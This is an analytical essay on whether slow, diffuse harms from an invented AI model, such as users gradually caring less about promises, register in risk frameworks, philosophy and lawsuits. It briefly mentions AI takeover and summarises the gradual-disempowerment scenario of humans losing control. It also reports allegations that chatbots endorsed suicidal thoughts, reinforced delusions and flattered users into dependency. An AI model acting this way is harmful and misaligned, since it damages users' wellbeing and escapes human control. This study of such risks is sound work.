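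Incident reporting works best for unusual harms. If a new drug turned patients' skin blue, doctors would soon suspect the drug. If it made heart attacks 10% more common, the extra ones would look like any other heart attack, and someone would have to compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't to find the effect. The assistant's effect is hard to notice for the same reason. People have always cancelled dinners, so a cancellation the assistant caused looks like any other.

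Reports can still give an early hint of a slow harm that occasionally produces a dramatic case. If several families reported that a relative had abandoned them after long conversations with the same chatbot, its developer might begin to wonder whether it had milder effects on other users. The EU Code also asks signatories to look beyond incidents by monitoring how a model affects people after release. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the EU's AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that analysing how people use a model can support this monitoring and contribute to risk assessments. Such an analysis would not show whether users' values had changed.

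### How a slow harm scores under the EU Code

The Code deals with "systemic risks" and does not define a catastrophe as a single event. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples, including risks to public mental health and democratic processes. A signatory could reasonably put value corruption on its initial list.

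The signatory would then consider what kind of risk it was, using the three essential and six contributing characteristics of a systemic risk listed in Appendix 1. The table gives rough judgments of how each applies to the invented assistant. The Code has no formula for adding them up.

| Characteristic | Status in the Code | The invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Essential | Doubtful, since ordinary competence is enough |
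| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Plausible, if many of its users live there |
| Impact can spread at scale | Essential | Yes, through 100 million users |
| Increases with capability | Contributing | Partly, if better advice attracts more use |
| Increases with reach | Contributing | Yes |
| High velocity | Contributing | No, it takes years |
| Compounds or sets off other risks | Contributing | Possibly, if people who expect broken promises stop keeping their own |
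| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Possibly |
| A few actors can cause a disproportionate impact | Contributing | Yes, since one developer's choices affect every user |

Slowness therefore counts against the assistant in only one row, and that row isn't essential. The Commission's chapter includes high velocity because a fast risk may outpace attempts to reduce it. That is sensible, but a slow risk can also grow unchecked if nobody tries to reduce it. A signatory could also give more weight to the assistant's reach, or to the possibility that its effects are hard to undo.

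The bigger obstacle is the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models, which the experts who led the drafting describe as the core of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The drift in people's values would arguably meet this requirement only while the best assistants were the only ones good enough for 100 million people to trust with their private obligations. Once a cheaper model gave equally good advice, the drift would continue but would no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

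For the four risks that everyone must assess, the Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. For any other risk, they can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. If a signatory did identify value corruption as a systemic risk, this exception would let it use a risk threshold like the one sketched for the assistant in the previous section.

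Treating value corruption as a form of harmful manipulation, which signatories already have to assess, would require them to use levels of capability. It would also leave out the assistant, because the Code's definition, like OpenAI's, requires a "strategic distortion". Under the Code, the distortion must also target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code particularly emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't detect, so it could cover a slow campaign. The AI Act separately bans certain manipulative systems, whether or not their developers have signed the Code.

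Signatories must write scenarios describing how a model might bring about each risk they identify. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that at their third meeting, in March 2026, they discussed how to identify such scenarios for manipulation and how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of capability. A scenario could easily describe slow harm. For example, the owner of a companion app might spend a year nudging lonely users towards a political party. But a developer that looks only for people trying to manipulate users will overlook the assistant, whose owner does not know what it is doing and would not want it to.

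### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Philosophers have also tended to think of the worst catastrophes as events. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), one of the best-known works on the subject, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but a permanent dictatorship would also qualify. Ord says he means a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum".

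Defining a catastrophe as a single event can still leave room for slow harm. A chess player may lose through a dozen slightly weak moves, even though there is one move after which she can no longer save the game. Humanity might likewise lose its potential at a particular moment, after the causes had built up for decades. Ord defines a catastrophe by what is lost, which leaves open how long the loss took. People who look for existential risks go wrong if they assume that the causes must be sudden too.

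In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most discussion of AI has treated catastrophe as a single event. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that takes over the world. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually have a large combined effect.

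Her mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a fault in one model, spreads through connections to other systems. It may then grow, because other systems build on the error or because its effects feed back to where it started. Eventually the whole system may reach a threshold at which one more small disturbance changes it abruptly.

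Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Fake evidence is so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate, and anyone who has fallen for one manipulation is easier to manipulate again. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. People censor themselves because they assume that someone is always watching. Each problem might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to manage. For instance, a blackout is harder for a government to handle when people don't believe what it tells them.

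Value corruption could be one more of these disruptions. A society whose members care less about promises would probably cope worse with an emergency, when people have to rely on strangers. But Kasirzadeh's account still ends with a collapse, so a change in values would matter only so far as it made the collapse more likely. If people became steadily more selfish but society did not collapse, the change would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

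Her account also shows how a single-incident rule can mislead an investigator. If the final trigger were a cyberattack that killed 200 people, California's definition would cover it. The investigator's report would describe the attack but might not mention how the country had become unable to recover from it over the previous 15 years.

Bales, whose polycrisis threat model the first section introduced, divides a similar argument into three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the harms taken separately, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. To illustrate the second claim, if people stop keeping informal promises but the courts still work, they can sign more contracts. If AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts but people still keep their word, they can manage with fewer contracts.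 If both happen, it becomes difficult to make any agreement with a stranger.

The words "or constitute" make this model accommodate slow harm better than Kasirzadeh's, because the accumulated harms can themselves be the catastrophe, with no collapse at the end. Bales also assumes a fairly ordinary future in which power remains divided among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for humans to respond, and no AI pursues a goal without limit. But he claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside most of the ways AI might help, so he does not estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

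### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in six steps that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it.

1. People take part in large systems such as economies, cultures and states. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep the systems in line deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
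3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that gets rich by replacing its workers can use the money to influence the law, and a favourable law can make it richer.
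6. If the systems all drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence what happens. In the end they might not be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the influence people have without trying. Workers receive around 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so at present an economy can hardly grow without serving people. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them reasonably content. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose their influence this way without any single catastrophic event. They might even become richer for a while as their influence declined, and a government that watched only living standards would not notice the problem.

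The part about culture comes closest to value corruption. Kulveit and colleagues treat values, beliefs and practices as things that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. In the past, a community that followed a ruinous idea far enough tended to fail, and the idea died out with it, which limited how harmful ideas could become. AI systems that create and pass on ideas themselves could weaken this limit and speed up the competition. People took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and they may have much less time to adapt to new harms of this kind.

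Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, but what humans want can change. Suppose that over 20 years people come to want exactly what AI-run companies can supply most cheaply. By this definition, the economy has become better aligned, although the people of 20 years ago might have been horrified. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that culture shapes what people want, and reply that one can still study how culture affects people's welfare. That is fair, but it requires an idea of welfare that doesn't depend entirely on what people currently want.

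By the same argument, a change in values could matter even to someone who cares only about power, because voting and consumer choice protect people only as long as they object to what is happening. A population that had come to like the new arrangements would still have the vote but no reason to use it against them.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving the social part of their mechanisms largely unexplained. He thinks they treat society as passively shaped by technology. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and they give little attention to how people interpret a technology, organise against it, and change its course. He points to the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, who demanded rules on AI use in 2023. He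 also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ so much.

He proposes that the expectation of very powerful AI could transform society before such AI exists. People who believe it is coming might stop it, speed it up or fight over it. He calls this a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI development causes a radical break with the past.

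The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the companies that gain from replacing workers would also gain influence over governments and public opinion, the means people would use to resist. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But Jedlička is right that a list of pressures in one direction can't show which side will win. That also depends on how strong the opposition would be and when it would come.

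His objection does little to weaken the claims about how things work today. His examples support them, since a strike is effective only if the employer needs the strikers. The objection is also compatible with the conditional claim that people would lose influence if AI replaced their work and thought. But it raises doubts about how far and how fast the replacement would go. A good deal then depends on timing, because workers have the most power to resist while they are still needed, which may be before most of them see a reason to.

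The objection somewhat weakens the claim that AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively, because a government under pressure can change the rewards. It most weakens the claim about systems affecting one another. The connections that let a company use its money to get favourable laws also let angry, unemployed voters get the company taxed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the first effect outweighing the second for a long time, and they give reasons to fear this but don't show that it will happen.

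The final step is also less secure because it requires the drift to be global. If Europe protects its workers and the United States doesn't, some people will keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those who resist AI will lose out to competitors who don't, and this may well apply to countries too. That reply is serious, but the outcome would depend on trade, war and politics in ways nobody can predict with much confidence.

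Jedlička does not claim to have refuted the gradual scenarios. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He gives no way to tell when resistance would be decisive. His criticism is a good reason to be less confident in the whole chain, and it applies in much the same way to the steady weakening of society that Kasirzadeh describes.

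This argument is much weaker when applied to value corruption. Jedlička relies partly on reactance, the tendency of people who feel that a freedom is under threat to try to get it back. The textile workers could see the machines that were taking their living, whereas a user of the invented assistant sees a tactful message that gets her out of a dinner, and feels freer. Jedlička himself also describes the opposite tendency, for people to grow attached to AI systems and defend them, which seems a more likely response from the assistant's users than rioting.

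## Diffuse harm and the lack of an identifiable victim

Even a user who came to dislike the assistant would have trouble naming anyone it had hurt. A diffuse harm may have no identifiable victim to sympathise with, no large loss to any one person, and no loss that can be traced to its cause. People often confuse these problems, but each can occur alone. If a vaccine will kill 30 people out of 10 million, each death is an enormous loss, but nobody knows in advance who will die. If a thief takes one cent from every account at a bank, the bank knows exactly who lost what, but each loss is trivial. If a factory worker who smoked gets lung cancer, he is an identifiable victim with a terrible loss, but his doctors may never know what caused it.

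### Nobody to sympathise with

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified from statistical lives in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". An identified life is that of a known person in danger. A statistical life is one that a policy will save or end somewhere in a population, though nobody can say whose. Schelling observed that strangers will send money to a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but few will be moved if lower taxes make a state's hospitals slightly worse and a few more patients die.

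Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes of this difference and found support mainly for one, which is that rescuing an identified victim saves a large proportion of the people at risk. A single trapped miner is the only person in danger, whereas each user of the hypothetical assistant is one of a hundred million.

Donors usually know something about an identified victim, so they may be responding to those details rather than to the fact that the victim has been identified. Small and Loewenstein (2003) removed the details in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*. In their laboratory study, participants could compensate others who had lost money. They were more willing to do so when chance had already picked the losers than when it was about to, though they knew nothing about the losers in either case. In a field study,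 people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit.

People's preference for helping identified victims is hard to correct by explaining it to them. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who were taught about the preference gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. The preference also seems to depend on there being only one victim. In *The "identified victim" effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), a picture and other identifying details raised contributions considerably for one person but made essentially no difference for a group of eight.

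Later evidence points to a much weaker effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Identification would then explain 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. A randomly chosen participant who had heard about an identified victim would be more generous than a randomly chosen participant who had heard about a statistical victim about 53% of the time. The effect appeared reliable mainly under favourable conditions, such as a request for money for a single photographed child living in poverty.

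Two large replications then found no effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans, who were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 work, also in 2024. According to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, they estimated that the effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.3% of the variation. That interval just includes the meta-analysis's estimate of 0.25%, so the two results are compatible, and the effect under ordinary conditions is either tiny or absent.

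The identifiable victim effect can't explain much about risk assessment. The experiments measured small donations by members of the public, and professionals who estimate expected deaths may think differently. More importantly, the disasters that developers already track have no identified victims either. Nobody knows who would die in an engineered epidemic, yet OpenAI tests whether its models could help someone cause one.

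Sympathy may matter more to the public and to legislators, who respond to individual stories. The developer of the hypothetical assistant has a list of its users, so the people affected are not anonymous in Schelling's sense, but none of them seems to have lost very much.

### Nobody whose loss is large

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

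Parfit thinks they all still act wrongly. One reason might be that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. The other reason doesn't depend on that claim. An act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan denies that torturers could cause a victim pain through turns of a switch that each make no difference to how the victim feels. If no turn made a difference, the last setting would feel the same as the first, and it obviously doesn't. So at least one turn must change how the victim feels, and each torturer risks making that turn. Kagan compares this with buying a chicken from a butcher who orders 25 more whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a whole order, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken ordered.

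Julia Nefsky replied in "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011) that the torture case may have no such trigger. A heap of sand stops being a heap if you remove enough grains one at a time, but it doesn't follow that one particular grain made the difference. Similarly, the victim might start giving a different answer about his pain at some turn without the pain having changed at that turn. Nefsky later argued that an act can help bring about an outcome that would have happened without it.

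This dispute matters less for the invented assistant than it may seem to, because a single developer is behind every conversation with all 100 million users, while each reorganised torturer does only a thousandth of the work. The developer is more like a torturer before the reorganisation, who can't say that someone else turned the switch.

The developer's assessors could still recreate the puzzle by dividing up the work. If they reviewed each monthly update separately, they would find a change too small for anyone to notice. They could honestly approve all 60 updates and so let through the whole five-year drift. The same could happen if ten companies shared the users and each examined only its own product.

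Kagan's chickens are also a fairly good model for promises, because a person usually either keeps a promise or breaks it. A slightly weaker commitment usually makes no difference to what someone does. But if each user makes ten promises a month, and the drift leads them to break one in a thousand that they would otherwise have kept, people would break a million more promises every month, each made to a particular person. Most would be about minor things like a dinner, but some would be about serious ones like a lift to hospital. Small changes in the people who use the assistant can therefore cause large losses for others, some of whom may never have used it.

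### Small shifts and extreme cases

In "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations" (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the question of why one person has high blood pressure, which doctors naturally ask, from the question of why a whole population does. People with dangerously high readings are at the upper end of a continuous distribution, so a small rise in the average can push many more people past any given danger point. Rose and Day later compared 52 populations in 32 countries and found that a population's average alcohol intake had a correlation of 0.97 with its share of heavy drinkers.

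The hypothetical assistant moves users' average commitment to promises by 0.2 standard deviations in ten months, assuming the monthly effects add up. The table shows how many of the 100 million users would fall below three possible cut-offs, measured from the original average, if commitment follows a bell curve and everyone moves by the same amount.

| Cut-off below the original average | Share below it at the start | Share after ten months | Additional people |
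|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 million |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 million |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.26% | 120,000 |

The proportional increase is larger further from the average. The number of people beyond one standard deviation rises by about a third, while the number beyond three nearly doubles. Suppose people at least two standard deviations below the average regularly let down business partners and children. There would be 1.3 million more such people, all of whom were already close to the cut-off and had changed by no more than 0.2 standard deviations.

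The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the users moved by 0.4 standard deviations and the other half not at all, the average shift would be the same, but 1.6 million more people would pass the middle cut-off. If the assistant instead reduced the spread between users by 10%, as it might well do by giving everyone similar advice, the increase at that cut-off would disappear. Real distributions can also differ most from a bell curve at the extremes, where there are the fewest people to check.

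Rose also had the advantage of knowing what high blood pressure leads to, because researchers could count strokes. Nobody has shown that people become much more harmful when they are two standard deviations below the average in keeping promises, or at any other point. The argument shows that a shift too small to matter to the average user may add a great deal to total harm, but someone still has to find out what happens at the extremes.

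Rose also described a consequence he called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. When he wrote, women under 30 had a low individual risk of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, but they had about half of all such children because there were so many of them. An assessor who looked only at the users most at risk from the assistant could likewise miss much of the harm.

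### Nobody whose loss can be traced

After ten months, 3.6 million users are below the middle cut-off, but 2.3 million of them would have been there without the assistant. The chance that the assistant put any particular one of them there is about 37%. In an American civil suit, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If these statistics were the only evidence, all 3.6 million would lose, including the 1.3 million whom the assistant had changed. After about 16 months, the chance would pass 50%, and everyone below the cut-off could win, including the 2.3 million who would have been there anyway.

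Besides statistics, plaintiffs can describe when they started using a product and what happened next. But this history helps only if the change was large enough to notice and nothing else explains it. A user who has become less reliable over ten months may also have had a baby, changed jobs or made less reliable friends.

Rose pointed out that the usual comparison between people who were exposed to something and people who weren't fails when everyone is exposed. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because genes would explain who got it. An AI assistant that nearly everyone uses would create the same difficulty. People who avoided it would differ from other people in many ways, and its influence might still reach them through their friends. If several assistants had similar effects, it would also be unclear which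 one was responsible.

Courts have found ways around part of this problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. This solves the problem of not knowing which of several AI assistants caused a harm. But the court could assume that the drug had caused the injuries, and causation is the hardest thing to show when the harm is a change in values.

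### Social media in court

Lawsuits over addictive social media show how far courts will go in addressing a harm that builds up slowly and has many possible causes. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, says that Meta and YouTube plan to appeal.

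Lawyers chose her case as one of several tests for thousands of others. None of the other test cases in Los Angeles had produced a verdict by early November. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers either settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. The next trial was to cover two more teenagers, who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. Meta settled with the second of them after jury selection began, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap settled with both three days later. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

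State governments have obtained more. In August, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory for up to $18 billion and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. About $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Meta's competitors. A New Mexico judge imposed a larger penalty of $25 billion in October, but that case concerned data privacy and hate speech.

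The K.G.M. verdict shows that a jury can hold companies responsible for a condition that has other causes and no single date of injury. But the case concerned one person with depression and anxiety, and the jurors could consider how she had used the platforms and how ill she had become. The verdict doesn't show that a court would accept a claim for a harm too small to cause symptoms.

### Chatbots in court

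The suits over chatbots are at an earlier stage. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. A judge appointed their lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No chatbot suicide case appears to have reached a verdict by early December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), published on 1 December, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

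Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2025. Causation is one of the points in dispute. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's reply that, to the extent that the death had a cause, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to it. The developer of the invented assistant could hardly use this defence, because users do exactly what the developer intends, but those users have no injury to sue over.

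The case closest to value corruption is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account. In January he became interested in Stoicism and asked ChatGPT whether it was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot led him from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They say he had no history of mental illness and that investigators identified these conversations as a contributing factor.

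The court has not yet tested these allegations. Many teenagers also discovered Nietzsche before chatbots existed and came to no harm. But if the family is right, a slow change in the boy's beliefs about life contributed to his death. He had chosen to have the conversations and had checked at the start that the philosophy was safe.

Eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Most of the harms they cite are physical or can lead to physical harm, such as violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice. They also cite harm to critical thinking, and argue that OpenAI's models build dependency by flattering users and imitating emotion.

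### Acute cases and the diffuse harm behind them

The states' legal theories are better suited to a diffuse harm than the families' are. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, which concerns harm to the public. A state bringing such a claim could point to higher rates of a problem across its population, much as Rose did, and doesn't have to build its case around one injured person.

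Even so, these theories probably wouldn't cover the invented assistant. A consumer protection claim of this kind requires a misleading statement, and the developer may never have said anything about its users' values. The states' nuisance claim concerns danger to residents' health, which the assistant doesn't affect. The states also ask the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. An assistant that faithfully followed its users' values as they changed might satisfy that demand.

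In the families' cases, a change in beliefs matters only as a step towards an injury. If Mathias Habib had lived and merely come to hold a bleaker philosophy than his parents, they would have had nothing to sue over. This limit is sensible, since courts shouldn't decide which philosophy a young man holds. But it means that an assessor could learn little, even from a long series of successful suits, about how many other users had changed in the same direction.

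The likely remedies have the same limit. Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and treats the people in most danger, from a population strategy, which tries to move the average. The Habib family says that ChatGPT should have alerted someone when Mathias asked about ending his life. Such a system might save lives, and it is much easier to justify than trying to control what chatbots say about Nietzsche, but it would leave the average unchanged. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that in August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. These protections also mostly target high-risk cases.

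Meta's settlement is closer to a population strategy, because it changes the product for teenagers who have no diagnosis and never sued anyone. It is the best evidence that acute cases can lead to action on a diffuse harm. It helped that the acute and diffuse harms were of the same kind. A teenager who loses an hour of sleep to Instagram has a milder form of a problem that the courts had already seen, and the same feature may cause both. A cancelled dinner is not a milder form of suicide, so a company could prevent every death of the kind the families describe without slowing the drift in the invented case.

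Trials could also help by making public what companies know about how their products affect ordinary users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify in the Los Angeles trial that ended in settlements. The Straits Times notes that settling early spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. The coordinated ChatGPT cases might still make such documents public, but only if some of the families refuse to settle.

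## Whether a change in values is a harm

Suppose a trial forced the developer of the hypothetical assistant to publish its internal research, and the research showed that users had come to care less about keeping promises. An assessor would know that the change had happened but would still have to decide how bad it was. This is hard to judge for a change in values, though easy for a death or a stolen dollar, and critics can use the difficulty to argue for leaving such changes out of risk assessment.

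1. To say how severe an outcome is, an assessor needs a standard by which somebody has lost something.
2. The assessor can judge a change in values by the person's old values, by the new ones, or by an outside standard.
3. Reasonable people dispute each of these.
4. An assessor who has only disputed standards can't assign a severity.
5. Risk assessment should leave out any outcome to which nobody can assign a severity.

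Premise 1 is hard to deny, but a change in values can also cause losses that nobody disputes. If a broken promise makes a patient miss her dialysis, an assessor can record the injury without taking a view on promises. So the argument concerns only the losses that remain after the assessor has counted ordinary injuries. No longer living among people who keep their word is one such loss.

A change in values can also be judged by how it came about, which Premise 2 leaves out. Including this gives four standards: whether the person would have endorsed the change beforehand, whether they endorse it afterwards, whether it came about in an acceptable way, and whether the resulting values are good.

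We can apply these questions to cases most people already have an opinion about. A student arrives at university wanting to be rich and leaves wanting to teach history. An atheist becomes a devout Catholic after years of reading. A man who used to gamble for fun comes to care more about the casino than about his daughter. A recruit joins a cult at a retreat where she gets little sleep and is never alone, and then drops her family. John Newton, who captained slave ships in the early 1750s, publishes a pamphlet against the trade in 1788. The last case is the assistant. The table gives rough answers, and a "no" counts against the change.

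| Case | Endorsed beforehand? | Endorsed afterwards? | Acceptable process? | Good values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Often unclear | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Religious conversion | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Addiction | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Cult | No | Yes, while she stays | No | No |
| Abolition of slavery | No | Yes | Mostly, for Newton | Yes |
| The assistant | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |

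### The earlier self

Counting a change in values as a harm unless the person would have endorsed it beforehand protects people against cults, because a recruit would have been appalled to learn what she was about to become. But the atheist might have been appalled too, and this standard implies that whoever changed John Newton's mind about the slave trade harmed him, since he later recalled having had no scruples about the trade while he was in it.

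Sometimes the earlier self has no informed opinion about the change. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. You don't know what it would be like, and it would change what you want, so you can't sensibly work out in advance how good it would be for you. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. She suggests that people can still choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life and the new preferences will be like.

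This objection applies less strongly to the assistant than to vampires. Everybody knows people who are rather casual about promises, so a new user could form a reasonable opinion about becoming one of them. But nobody asks her for that opinion, and Paul's advice is for someone who knows she faces a choice. A user who wants to get out of a dinner doesn't know that she is also choosing whether to become more casual about promises.

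### The later self

A student who now wants to teach history probably knows more about history, and about himself, than he did at 18. That is a good reason to ask people what they think of a change in their values after it happens. But because an effective cult will produce members who are glad they joined, their approval is a poor test of whether the cult harmed them.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is possible without the person noticing, as when the fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A girl whose country bars her from school may come to say that she never wanted to study. Her contentment is real, but it is weak evidence that the ban did her no harm. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those that come from learning or from deliberately training yourself to want what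 you can have, which may be wise. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the possibilities change back, so if the school opened and the girl enrolled at once, her earlier indifference was probably adaptive.

Elster's account of sour grapes fits some later effects of the assistant. A user whose friends have stopped inviting her might decide that she never liked dinner parties. But the account doesn't fit the beginning of the drift, when the assistant gives her a new option, a graceful excuse, and she likes it because it is available and pleasant. Elster's account explains why people's approval may be worthless when they have lost something, but it leaves fairly open how much their approval is worth when they have gained something.

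### How the change came about

In her series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. In one of her examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz and listens for weeks until he loves it. In another, a woman's cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love jazz. Ammann tentatively explains the difference by saying that the man directed the process himself and could have slowed or stopped it at any point.

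Ammann finds it harder to classify the change in someone who comes to love jazz because a recommendation system kept serving him videos about it. Nobody coerced him, but he didn't set out to change, and the system may have weakened his ability to step back. The assistant's users are in a similar position. They can stop at any time, but they have no reason to stop a process they haven't noticed. Ammann presents her criterion as a starting point, and a regulator would need a more exact one.

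The philosopher John Christman offered a more exact test in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991). A desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had. They must also have been able to reflect on it without deceiving themselves. The cult recruit fails this test because she was too exhausted and isolated to reflect, while the Catholic passes if she thought about what was happening to her and carried on.

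The test requires someone to imagine how the user would have reacted to a full account of the drift, but her reaction depends on when she hears it. At the start she would judge by her old values, which makes the test much like endorsement beforehand, and after five years she would judge by her new ones. Christman's conditions still exclude people who can't think clearly, but the assistant's users can think clearly the whole time.

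A bad process can also lead to good values. Most slaveholders in the American South lost their slaves because they lost a war, whether or not they had considered the arguments for abolition. If some of them later accepted abolition because they had to live with it, they adapted in the way Elster distrusted, but hardly anyone would call them victims of value corruption. Similarly, five-year-olds learn to share at school long before they can assess an argument for sharing.

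### What the new values are

One alternative is to judge the new values themselves, which Nguyen (2024) does in *Value Capture* without relying on a list of correct values. Value capture happens when somebody whose values are rich, or still forming, adopts a simplified version of those values from outside and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen gives the example of two people who spent a European holiday skipping operas and cancelling dinners because they hadn't yet reached the step goals on their fitness trackers.

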